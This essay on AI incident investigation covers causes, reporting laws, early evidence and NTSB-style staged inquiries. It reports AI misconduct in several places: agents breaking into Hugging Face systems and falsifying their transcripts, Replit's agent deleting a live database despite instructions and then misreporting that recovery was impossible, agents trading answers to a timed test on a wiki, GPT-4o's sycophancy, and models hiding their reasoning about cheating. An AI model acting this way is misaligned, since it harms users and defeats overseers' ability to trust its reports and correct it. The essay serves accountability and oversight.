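# How AI incident investigations should balance speed against rigor in assigning causes

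## What is the cause of an AI incident, and what cannot wait for it?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Investigators try to establish what happened and why, so that the people who run the system can stop the harm and keep it from happening again. Aviation and medicine have worked this way for decades, but the practice is new in AI. As in those fields, some decisions must be made within hours, while establishing the cause reliably can take months. Waiting for the full account may let the harm continue, but investigators who announce a cause on the first day may blame the wrong system or company, leaving engineers to spend their time repairing the wrong thing.

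In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The public explanation changed several times as evidence came in. Part of the trouble in cases like this is that people use the word "cause" to mean several different things.

### Which events count

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that the organisations that collect reports disagree about whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, and uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.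 The European Union's AI Act also counts only actual harm. California and New York do the same, with one exception for models that deceive their developers.

There is a good case for using the wider definition when the aim is to learn about causes. If an agent deletes a database and a backup restores it a minute later, the deletion has the same causes as it would have had without a backup. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. When one flawed model runs in thousands of deployments, the same failure could be counted as one incident or as thousands.

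### Four questions in one

Many of the hardest cases involve agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The reasoning, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called its chain of thought. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need these transcripts. Public incident databases usually lack them because companies contribute voluntarily and transcripts can be sensitive.

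The question "what caused it?" can mean several things. In an invented example, a freight company uses an agent to reschedule late deliveries. A software vendor built the agent on a model rented from an AI developer. At two in the morning, a database table holding 40,000 customer orders disappears, and the manager on duty asks what caused it. She could mean any of the following.

Attribution means establishing which system did it and who was operating it. The database's access log shows within the hour that the command came from the agent's account. But an employee or an intruder could have used the same account, so somebody still has to match the log against the agent's own transcript.

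By noon the engineers have read the transcript and know the sequence of events. The agent met an error message about a full disk, searched for something to remove, found a table whose name ended in "old" and deleted it. In its chain of thought, it remarked that the table looked like a stale copy.

*Why was that sequence possible?* Investigators need weeks to answer this from permission records, change histories and interviews. They find that the vendor gives every new agent full rights over the database. The freight company had switched off a human approval step in the spring because staff found it slow, and its backups had been failing since August. The engineers might also rerun the task with the table renamed to see whether the agent still deletes it.

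*Who is at fault?* This depends partly on the contract, the vendor's manual, and what each company knew and promised. A court could take a year or more to decide, and its answer need not follow from the answers to the other questions. Even though the agent issued the command, much of the blame might fall on the freight company if the vendor had warned its customers in writing never to switch off the approval step.

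At three in the morning, "the agent did it" is probably true, and it is useful. It does damage when people treat it as a finding of fault, such as that the AI developer sold a defective model, because an access log is not enough evidence for that. Premature attribution means naming a responsible system, party or cause before the evidence can rule out the main alternatives. People often do this by using a correct answer to one of the four questions as the answer to another.

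### Words for causes

Investigators distinguish between proximate causes and contributing factors. The proximate cause is the event or failure that led directly to the harm, here the delete command. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse. The full disk and the misleading name made the deletion more likely, and the broken backups made the harm worse.

A root cause is an underlying condition whose correction would prevent this kind of event, not just an exact repeat, from recurring. An incident may have several. Renaming the table would have saved it, but an agent with full rights and no supervision would sooner or later have deleted something else. The vendor's habit of granting full rights is a better candidate, and so is the freight company's habit of dropping approval steps without a review.

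Ezell and colleagues arrange causes in a similar chain for agents. The causes nearest to the harm are what they call cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. These errors arise from contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and system factors (training, standing instructions, the surrounding software). In their example, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious text is a contextual factor, and weak filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor. An account of the incident should include both, since blocking known malicious sites could address the first and better filtering could address the second.

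Sometimes the developer does not know what caused its model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. In an explanation quoted by Ezell and colleagues, the company said that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination, and it did not identify a single cause.

Probable cause is a more formal term. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, uses it for its finding of what most likely caused an accident. The board reaches this finding at the end of an investigation, long after publishing the basic facts. Rules for AI have been vaguer. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet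 described how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

### Decisions that cannot wait

The first step after an alert is triage, a quick judgement of whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who must respond. Responders make four decisions soon afterwards, none of which requires knowing the root cause.

**Containment** is action that stops further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. In the freight example, the manager can revoke the account's right to delete. That takes a minute and works equally well whether the agent, an employee or an intruder was using the account. It does little harm, though some deliveries run late. The measure to look for in the first hour is one that helps under every plausible explanation. Shutting down a model that hospitals depend on calls for more evidence, because the shutdown can itself do harm.

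**Preserving evidence** can conflict with containment. Restarting the agent may wipe its working memory. An overnight update from the vendor may replace the version that made the mistake, and many logging systems overwrite old entries on a schedule. So it is usually better to cut an agent's access than to delete or patch it, and to copy its state first if copying takes only minutes. Ezell and colleagues say developers and deployers should keep activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as changes made after deployment, documented safeguards and the approval chain. These records can help explain why the sequence of events was possible, but they are easy to forget when responding at three in the morning. Other companies will hold some of the evidence, so the freight company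 has to ask the vendor and the AI developer to save their copies too.

**Warning affected parties** matters to the customers whose orders vanished and to the vendor's other clients whose agents have the same rights. A useful warning can be as short as "An agent with full database rights deleted live data at one company, so check what rights yours has," which makes no claim about root cause or fault. A warning may also bring in evidence because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, signs of an AI incident are often scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and none of them can see everything.

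**Notifying authorities** is the decision for which legislators have set explicit deadlines.

### The legal deadlines

The table covers three laws. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones. New York sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The table follows the laws' wording, as given in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the text of SB 53 at CounselStack and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

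| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system (in some cases its deployer) | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Deadline | 2 days: widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. 10 days: a death. 15 days: other serious incidents | 15 days. 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours. 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
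| Clock starts | When the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | When the developer discovers the incident (or the imminent risk) | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief (24 hours: on discovering the imminent risk) |
| Cause at first notice | A link between system and harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one; for a death, suspicion is enough | No statement of cause | No statement of cause |
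| Incomplete first report | Yes, with a complete report to follow | Developer may file an amended report | Developer may file an amended report |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes on paper, since 2 August 2026, but with little reach before December 2027 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No; from 1 January 2027 |

The European periods of 2, 10 or 15 days are outer limits on how long a provider can spend finding out whether its system is linked to the harm. It must report immediately once it has established a link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link concerns only whether the system contributed to the harm, not why. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance also counts indirect links, such as a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only through a clinician's later decision. Under the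 same draft, a deployer who gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's obligations, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action after it first reports the incident. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article does not require their permission. The authorities have seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, so they too will often have to act before anyone has found the root cause.

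In the two American laws the first report has the same four elements: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. No field is for a cause. Questions of cause return through the definition, however. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
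- harm from a catastrophic risk, which in New York's text means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

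The last item can apply before anyone is harmed, but a developer can hardly tell deception from an ordinary mistake without some view of why the model acted as it did, and the reason is among the slowest things to establish. New York's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a judgement about cause, because it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute".

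New York handles this better than California, because its reporting deadline can run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California's duty as applying only once an incident has definitely taken place. Suppose a developer finds good evidence on 1 March that its model disabled a monitor to avoid detection, and confirms this on 20 March. New York's report would be due on 4 March. On Route Fifty's reading, California's would be due on 4 April, and a company could gain time by investigating more slowly. A court could read "discovering", the word in California's text, more strictly, but the incentive is still a poor one.

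The New York text also protects honest early reports. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also lets a large developer argue later that another person, entity or factor was responsible, so reporting an incident is not an admission of fault. Failing to report one can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

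Each of these clocks depends on somebody noticing the incident. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in generative-AI cloud services. A company without a good channel for outside complaints may start its clock late without knowing it.

### How far the laws reach in December 2026

The European duty has the least certain status of the three. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that decide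 which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Another amended provision exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards; systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Together, these provisions seem to mean that Article 73 clearly binds very few systems today, perhaps none.

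A separate European duty currently matters more for the largest AI developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and their responses to them. The chapter containing Article 55 has applied since August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

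Most incidents will not meet the American thresholds. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage would count only if the model had deceived its own developer in the way the definition describes. The freight company's lost orders would fall outside both state laws and probably Article 73. For incidents of that size, the companies involved decide among themselves whom to warn and how soon, subject to any applicable contracts and other laws.

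Even when a report is compulsory, the public may learn little from it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions for trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York's new office from 2028. Confidentiality makes it easier to report quickly, because a developer can file an uncertain first report and amend it later without a public retraction. But the other companies running the same model, and the people it harmed, will not hear of the incident from that report, so somebody has to warn them separately.

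## What can the first evidence show, and where does it mislead?

In the first hours of an AI incident, investigators usually have limited evidence, such as a dashboard number, some angry posts, a few log lines, or an apology from the agent. Each kind can settle certain questions quickly but tends to mislead in its own way.

### Automated alerts

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert from Microsoft, whose cloud hosts OpenAI's models. A monitor raises the alert when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail within an hour, and attaches a count of the errors. In this case, 52 errors were failed calls to one other service, 13 were timeouts, and only six came from expired login credentials, which were the cause. Engineers who followed the troubleshooting guide linked to the alert could see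 this quickly, but anyone who started with the most common error would have investigated the wrong problem first.

An alert can show within minutes that something measurable has changed, when it changed and in which service, but it seldom shows why it changed or whether anyone was harmed.

Alerts can also mislead, either by reporting problems that don't exist or by missing real ones. Chen and colleagues studied incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. In generative-AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, against 3.8% in the company's other cloud services. Missed incidents were the larger problem. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, the figure cited earlier, but only 13.7% of those in the other services. One reason for the gap is that nearly half of the generative-AI services were still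 in development or preview. Another is that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of software. Such a monitor detects a server that stops responding, but it can easily miss a model that promptly returns nonsense, because it records the request as successful. Microsoft's rates may well have improved since 2024, but monitors that measure only speed and errors will still tend to miss bad answers.

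AI providers therefore add monitors that read the content. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast filters check inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other tools review stored logs from time to time. These log reviews can find an incident days after it happened, so the time of an alert is a poor guide to when the incident occurred.

A good alert can help staff stop an incident quickly but leave the hardest question about it unanswered. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within an hour. Reviewing everything the agents had done took days, and afterwards the institute still could not say for certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the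 real world.

### Complaints and press reports

People are better than monitors at noticing that a model's answers have gone bad, but a little worse at locating the fault. In Microsoft's generative-AI services, 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, well below the monitors' rate. But 14.3% of the incidents that people reported had to move from one engineering team to another, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported. The same symptom can have several causes. A chatbot's gibberish may come from a faulty graphics chip, a wrong setting, a bug or something the customer did.

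Complaints can be enough to justify containment, as they were when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It did not need to know the cause to do this, because the update was the obvious recent change and the older version still worked.

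Users' reactions had misled OpenAI before they helped it. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, so the company released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked one answer, and people can like being flattered. Public complaints provide different information because readers can compare many answers and notice that the model praises everything.

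OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared just after the rollback, blames only the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May and quoted earlier, blames a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The model's memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

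The second account also covers why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company had given the trial results more weight than the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the written review that engineers produce after a service fails.

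Feedback appears in both accounts, so they do not contradict each other. But the first gives it as the cause, without hedging, and a reader at the end of April could reasonably have concluded that weighing feedback differently would solve the problem. Three days later, OpenAI described feedback as one of several factors and added a gap in the release process. It called even this second account an "early assessment" and described no counterfactual test, such as retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the flattery went away.

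Press reports bring complaints to a wider audience and sometimes prompt the company to reply or another witness to come forward. Their typical weakness is that many articles may rest on one person's posts. Ten articles about the same screenshot count as one piece of evidence, and a screenshot usually leaves out the earlier conversation that might explain it. The OECD's incident monitor can have the same problem because it finds cases by scanning reputable media.

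### An agent's account of its own failure

Much of the first coverage of the Replit incident relied on one person's posts, which relied partly on what the agent had written. Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing.

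According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission, violated explicit instructions and panicked when its database queries came back empty. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that he could not recover the data by rolling the system back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion described in the confession, but the confession was wrong about the recovery. Lemkin restored the data himself, and The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function. Nobody has established whether anything in the model corresponded to "panic".

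The facts missing from the confession matter more for prevention. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using the same database for previews, testing and live operation. A command issued during development could therefore reach live customer records. SaaStr's own account adds that the platform could not enforce a freeze on changes. The instruction to change nothing existed only as text in a conversation, where Lemkin had repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

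SaaStr also accuses the agent of lying and of trying to conceal the deletion. At least the false claim about recovery may have a more ordinary explanation. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Without those docs, an agent may invent an answer about what the product can do. Masad had an interest in this explanation, and outsiders cannot check it because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

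Replit responded by changing the system around the agent. It began separating development databases from live ones, gave the agent Replit's documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Someone working only from the agent's confession would probably have given it stricter instructions, which Lemkin had already tried.

When asked why it did something, a language model writes a plausible answer based on the text in its context, and that answer may not match the process that produced the action. Asking is still useful because parts of the answer are easy to check. If an agent says it deleted a table, engineers can check whether the table is gone. Claims that make people stop looking, such as "the data cannot be recovered", are the dangerous ones. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged that claim if he had known what he learned later.

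### Logs and transcripts

As in the freight example, an access log can show within an hour which account issued a command, and a transcript can give engineers the sequence of events on the first day. Neither record is complete. A log contains only what someone configured it to record, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Transcripts can also mislead because they show an incident only from the agent's side. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it does not pass on every error message from the terminal. The agent looks careless in the transcript alone, but comparing the transcript with the terminal's own log would reveal the messages it never received. When several agents work together, the explanation for one agent's action may be in another agent's transcript, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents'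 memory systems may not allow investigators to trace such links.

An agent may also tamper with the record. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, found that agents involved in the July 2026 intrusion had falsified some of their transcripts (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Investigators should therefore check the most important steps against records the agent could not change, such as the logs of the system it acted on.

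The chain of thought reliably shows what the model wrote before acting, and an explicit plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Slower experiments on the model can test whether its stated reason was the real one.

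### Traces that outsiders find

People with no access to a company's logs can sometimes find an agent's activity on the open internet. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. Within hours volunteers were finding similar traces on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The pages were good evidence of the behaviour itself, since anyone could read them.

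The evidence about who ran the agents was weaker. TechSpot lists the clues that pointed to OpenAI: usernames in the company's style, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. Anyone can choose a username, Azure has many customers, and a ChatGPT request may come from an ordinary user. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses are stronger evidence, but they could in principle have come from staff looking into the matter. Together the clues make OpenAI a strong suspect, though TechSpot notes that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. OpenAI could check far more quickly than any outsider by searching its own logs for the text that appeared on the wiki.

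Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has a sensible way to publish at this stage, which is to label what is still unknown. Its *Incident Investigations* list starts in September 2026 and includes posts by volunteers. One entry, from October, describes two automated workflows that used public web services to analyse a jazz recording, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models. One workflow had spread its code across 42 web addresses. The entry is marked "Model and operator unknown". Another entry with the same label describes searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery, a public service for scanning web addresses. Its title calls the activity only a potential new behaviour.

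Transluce names models when the evidence allows. A third October entry lists versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok that, during runs of public benchmarks, tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to block bots. According to the summary, no successful bypass has been established. The summary does not name who was running the models, and many customers can run the same model.

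This way of reporting helps website owners, who can block a pattern of requests without knowing which model sent them, but it leaves no company answerable for an anonymous agent. Outside searches are also prone to mistaking ordinary scripts for agents, and volunteers can search only where records are public. Five incidents on urlquery may therefore reflect the site's openness more than where agents are most active.

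### Asking an AI for the cause

Engineers can also give the early evidence to a language model and ask what went wrong. In 2024 Meta described such a system for its own staff. When an investigation opened, software narrowed thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred, and a language model then chose the five most likely causes. Meta reported 42% accuracy, meaning that the true cause was among the five suggestions in 42% of the past investigations it used as tests, with only the information available at the start. The system could suggest only code changes, so it could not have identified a worn-out chip or a customer's mistake as the cause. Meta warned that wrong suggestions could mislead engineers, and it withheld answers when the system's confidence was low.

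Newer models do better on a different kind of test. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven of them on 754 recreated faults in two small cloud applications, and let them query the system as an engineer would. The best results were 78% on one application and 68% on the other. These figures do not measure progress since 2024, because Meta's system worked on real investigations in a huge codebase and could not gather more evidence.

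GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since surpassed, often named the correct root cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. This happened in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. The benchmark has an answer key, but a responder handling a live incident has none and can't tell whether an unsupported answer is right.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could identify an incident's cause from the first written report alone. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, two Google services, GitHub and Atlassian, removed the sentences that gave away the cause, and asked eight models to supply it. One report concerned worldwide delays in Gmail. The cause was a configuration change that had affected how Gmail handled traffic, but the symptoms would fit many other faults. The benchmark's scores measure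 how closely a model's wording resembles the engineers' explanation, not how often the model is right, and Tran and colleagues caution that a wrong diagnosis can score well. The Gmail case suggests that even a better model can only guess if the report does not contain the evidence. It may be more useful at that stage to ask the model for several possible causes, and for the log entry that would rule out each one.

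### What disappears first

The table lists the evidence responders need to save, roughly from shortest-lived to longest-lived, though the order depends on each system's settings.

| Evidence | What destroys it | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent's memory and temporary files | Stopping or restarting the agent | A copy of the machine's memory and disk, and the agent's unfinished tasks |
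| Live pages and outside services | Clean-ups by the site's owner; edits by the agent | Dated copies of the pages, and the site's access records |
| States of files and databases | Recovery from a backup; continued work | A snapshot of the damaged state, taken before repair |
| Logs and transcripts | Scheduled overwriting | The raw records from every system involved, with their time zones |
| The model version and its settings | An update or a rollback | The model itself, its system prompt, and its list of tools and permissions |

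The German wiki shows that evidence on live pages can disappear. TechSpot quotes a message in which an agent warned that somebody seemed to be deleting the wiki's pages in alphabetical order, and suggested a backup page in case the current one vanished. A researcher who waited for a confirmed attribution before copying the pages might have found them already deleted.

Recovery can destroy evidence too. According to a Replit guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback discarded everything after the chosen point, including database changes and the "AI conversation context". A user who rolled back to recover deleted data could therefore lose the record of how the agent had deleted it. Replit's current documentation says that a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses otherwise, and that users can move forward again to a later checkpoint. Copying the damaged state before rolling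 back is still safer.

Model versions are easy to overlook because the product name stays the same. Over a few days in April 2025, "GPT-4o" meant the new model with its original system prompt, then the new model with a changed prompt, then the old model. During the day-long rollback, two users could have been talking to different versions at once. A conversation saved from that week is hard to interpret without a record of the version and prompt that produced it. After the rollback, users could no longer query the flattering version in ChatGPT, so OpenAI was best placed to test any theory about it.

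Outsiders can reduce that dependence by demanding early that a company keep its records. A group of US state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to do so after the intrusion into Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Such an instruction takes no position on cause or fault, so officials can send it on the first day. But logs of user data raise privacy concerns, as Sidhu and colleagues note. A full set of transcripts may include the private conversations of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the incident. Whoever keeps these records should limit who can open them and decide when to delete them.

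## How do accident investigation boards work fast without naming a cause early?

Transport investigators have dealt with fading evidence and impatient audiences for decades by publishing in stages. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) releases verified facts within days and urges safety measures as soon as it has grounds for them. It names a probable cause only at the end of an investigation. The agency generally tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

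### From the first call to the vote

The NTSB keeps specialists on call at all hours. After a major accident, some of them travel to the site as a "go team" led by an investigator-in-charge, who is a senior career investigator. Each specialist covers one subject, such as engines, weather or air traffic control, and leads a working group of people from the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. The largest investigations can involve more than 100 technical specialists, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

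The team first collects evidence that will not last. Staff take the flight recorders to Washington as quickly as they can, while the groups on site usually have four to ten days to document the scene. Each group writes its facts into shared field notes. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* requires every member to sign the notes before leaving. Members who dispute a passage still sign, but write their objection into the notes. The investigation therefore has a common record of facts, with disagreements marked, before anybody argues about causes. At the end of most days the groups meet to share their findings and can discuss whether the evidence already justifies an urgent recommendation.

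The NTSB tries to brief reporters daily while its team is on site, but it gives them only facts. The companies involved must be just as careful. The agency's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), written for company press officers, advises that a company can generally say after an accident whatever it could have said the day before. An airline may give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but it may not say that the aircraft had no maintenance problem relevant to the accident, because investigators must judge that. A manufacturer can announce a design change, in coordination with the agency, if it does not assign a cause. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have announced the rollback of its flattering GPT-4o model on the first day, but it would have had to leave out its initial explanation, which it expanded a few days later.

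The NTSB publishes a preliminary report about a month after the accident. The report contains no analysis, and the agency's *Media Resources* asks journalists not to speculate about the cause from it, since it covers only part of the evidence. Fact-gathering continues for months and sometimes includes a public hearing. The agency then opens a public docket of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other documents, so outsiders can examine the evidence before they read the official conclusion.

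NTSB staff analyse the facts without the companies and draft the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. In many cases, an office director can approve the report. In major cases, the board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, debate the draft in public. Opening one such meeting, the chairwoman, Homendy (2026), said that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time. Members decide by majority vote and can publish dissents.

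### Why boards leave out blame

Most countries follow a similar pattern because of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that maintains the annex, explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* that investigations aim solely to prevent future accidents and do not apportion blame or liability.

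The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, gives the timetable:

- Within 30 days, investigators produce a preliminary report of established facts. They should publish it if the accident has drawn heightened public attention.
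- Before the final report, the other participating countries get 30 days to comment on a draft, or 60 if they ask for more time. Investigators append any comments they do not accept.
- The final report should appear as soon as possible, and within 12 months if possible.
- If it is late, investigators publish a statement on every anniversary of the accident, covering their progress and any safety issues they have found.

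The anniversary statement matters for AI because a company under pressure tends to explain too much or say nothing. If an investigator has a fixed date for an update, they can say the cause is still unknown without seeming to hide something.

The U.S. Code also prohibits using any part of a board report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the board's report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a federal court in Washington state applied the rule in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, striking out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. A victim's lawyer can thus use the factual reports but has to prove the cause separately.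 This gives a company less reason to fight over the wording of the probable cause, though it still has good reason to worry about which facts enter the record.

### Companies as investigators

The NTSB has roughly 400 employees and investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 60 in other kinds of transport. It can't keep an expert on every engine and every airline's procedures, so under the party system it borrows experts from the companies involved.

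The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the limits on parties to an investigation. Only people with useful technical knowledge can take part, and companies cannot send lawyers. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may submit proposed findings, which go into the public docket, but they take no part in the analysis. They must hand over all relevant information and keep their opinions about the cause to themselves until the board adopts its final report. The agency can expel a party that breaks these rules.

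The system can also speed up repairs. A manufacturer's engineers may see a defect in the first week because they take part in the investigation. With the investigator-in-charge's permission, the company can then warn everyone who uses the same part, but it must not say how the part contributed to the accident.

One objection to the party system is that potential defendants help to collect the evidence. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies bearing on whether vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited, but it had withheld one on the military version of the aircraft. In Salon (1999), defenders of the party system argued that everyone in an investigation has a conflict of interest and that the conflicts balance out. Critics replied that the agency did not press companies hard enough for damaging information. *Safety in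 the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, concluded that the system works well under most circumstances, despite conflicts that could compromise an investigation or appear to. The Congressional Research Service (2006) recorded a proposal to draw more experts from government laboratories and universities.

The balancing argument seems right when the parties' interests conflict. An engine maker will check an airline's claims about maintenance, and a pilots' union will check both companies' claims. The argument is much weaker when one company holds the relevant knowledge, as Boeing did with its fuel-tank study. This is the case in many AI incidents, where the developer has the model, the training records and often the transcripts, and no other party would know what to ask for.

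NASA instead appoints a new board for each serious mishap. Most members come from NASA's own staff but from outside the project concerned, and the board reports to the official who appointed it. This gets knowledgeable people working quickly, but the agency is investigating itself. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, NASA activated a board the same day under a plan it already had. Members of Congress objected to NASA's control over the board, and the agency rewrote the board's charter to give it more independence. The board issued its first interim recommendations in April and its final report in August. The report named NASA's organisational failings as causes alongside the foam that had damaged the wing.

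### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Six days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, barred most helicopters from the stretch of the Potomac near the airport, and it later extended the restriction to 31 March.

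The NTSB (2025) released its preliminary report on 11 March, 41 days after the collision, with two urgent recommendations. It asked the FAA to close part of helicopter Route 4 whenever aeroplanes were using a particular runway, and to find another route for the helicopters.

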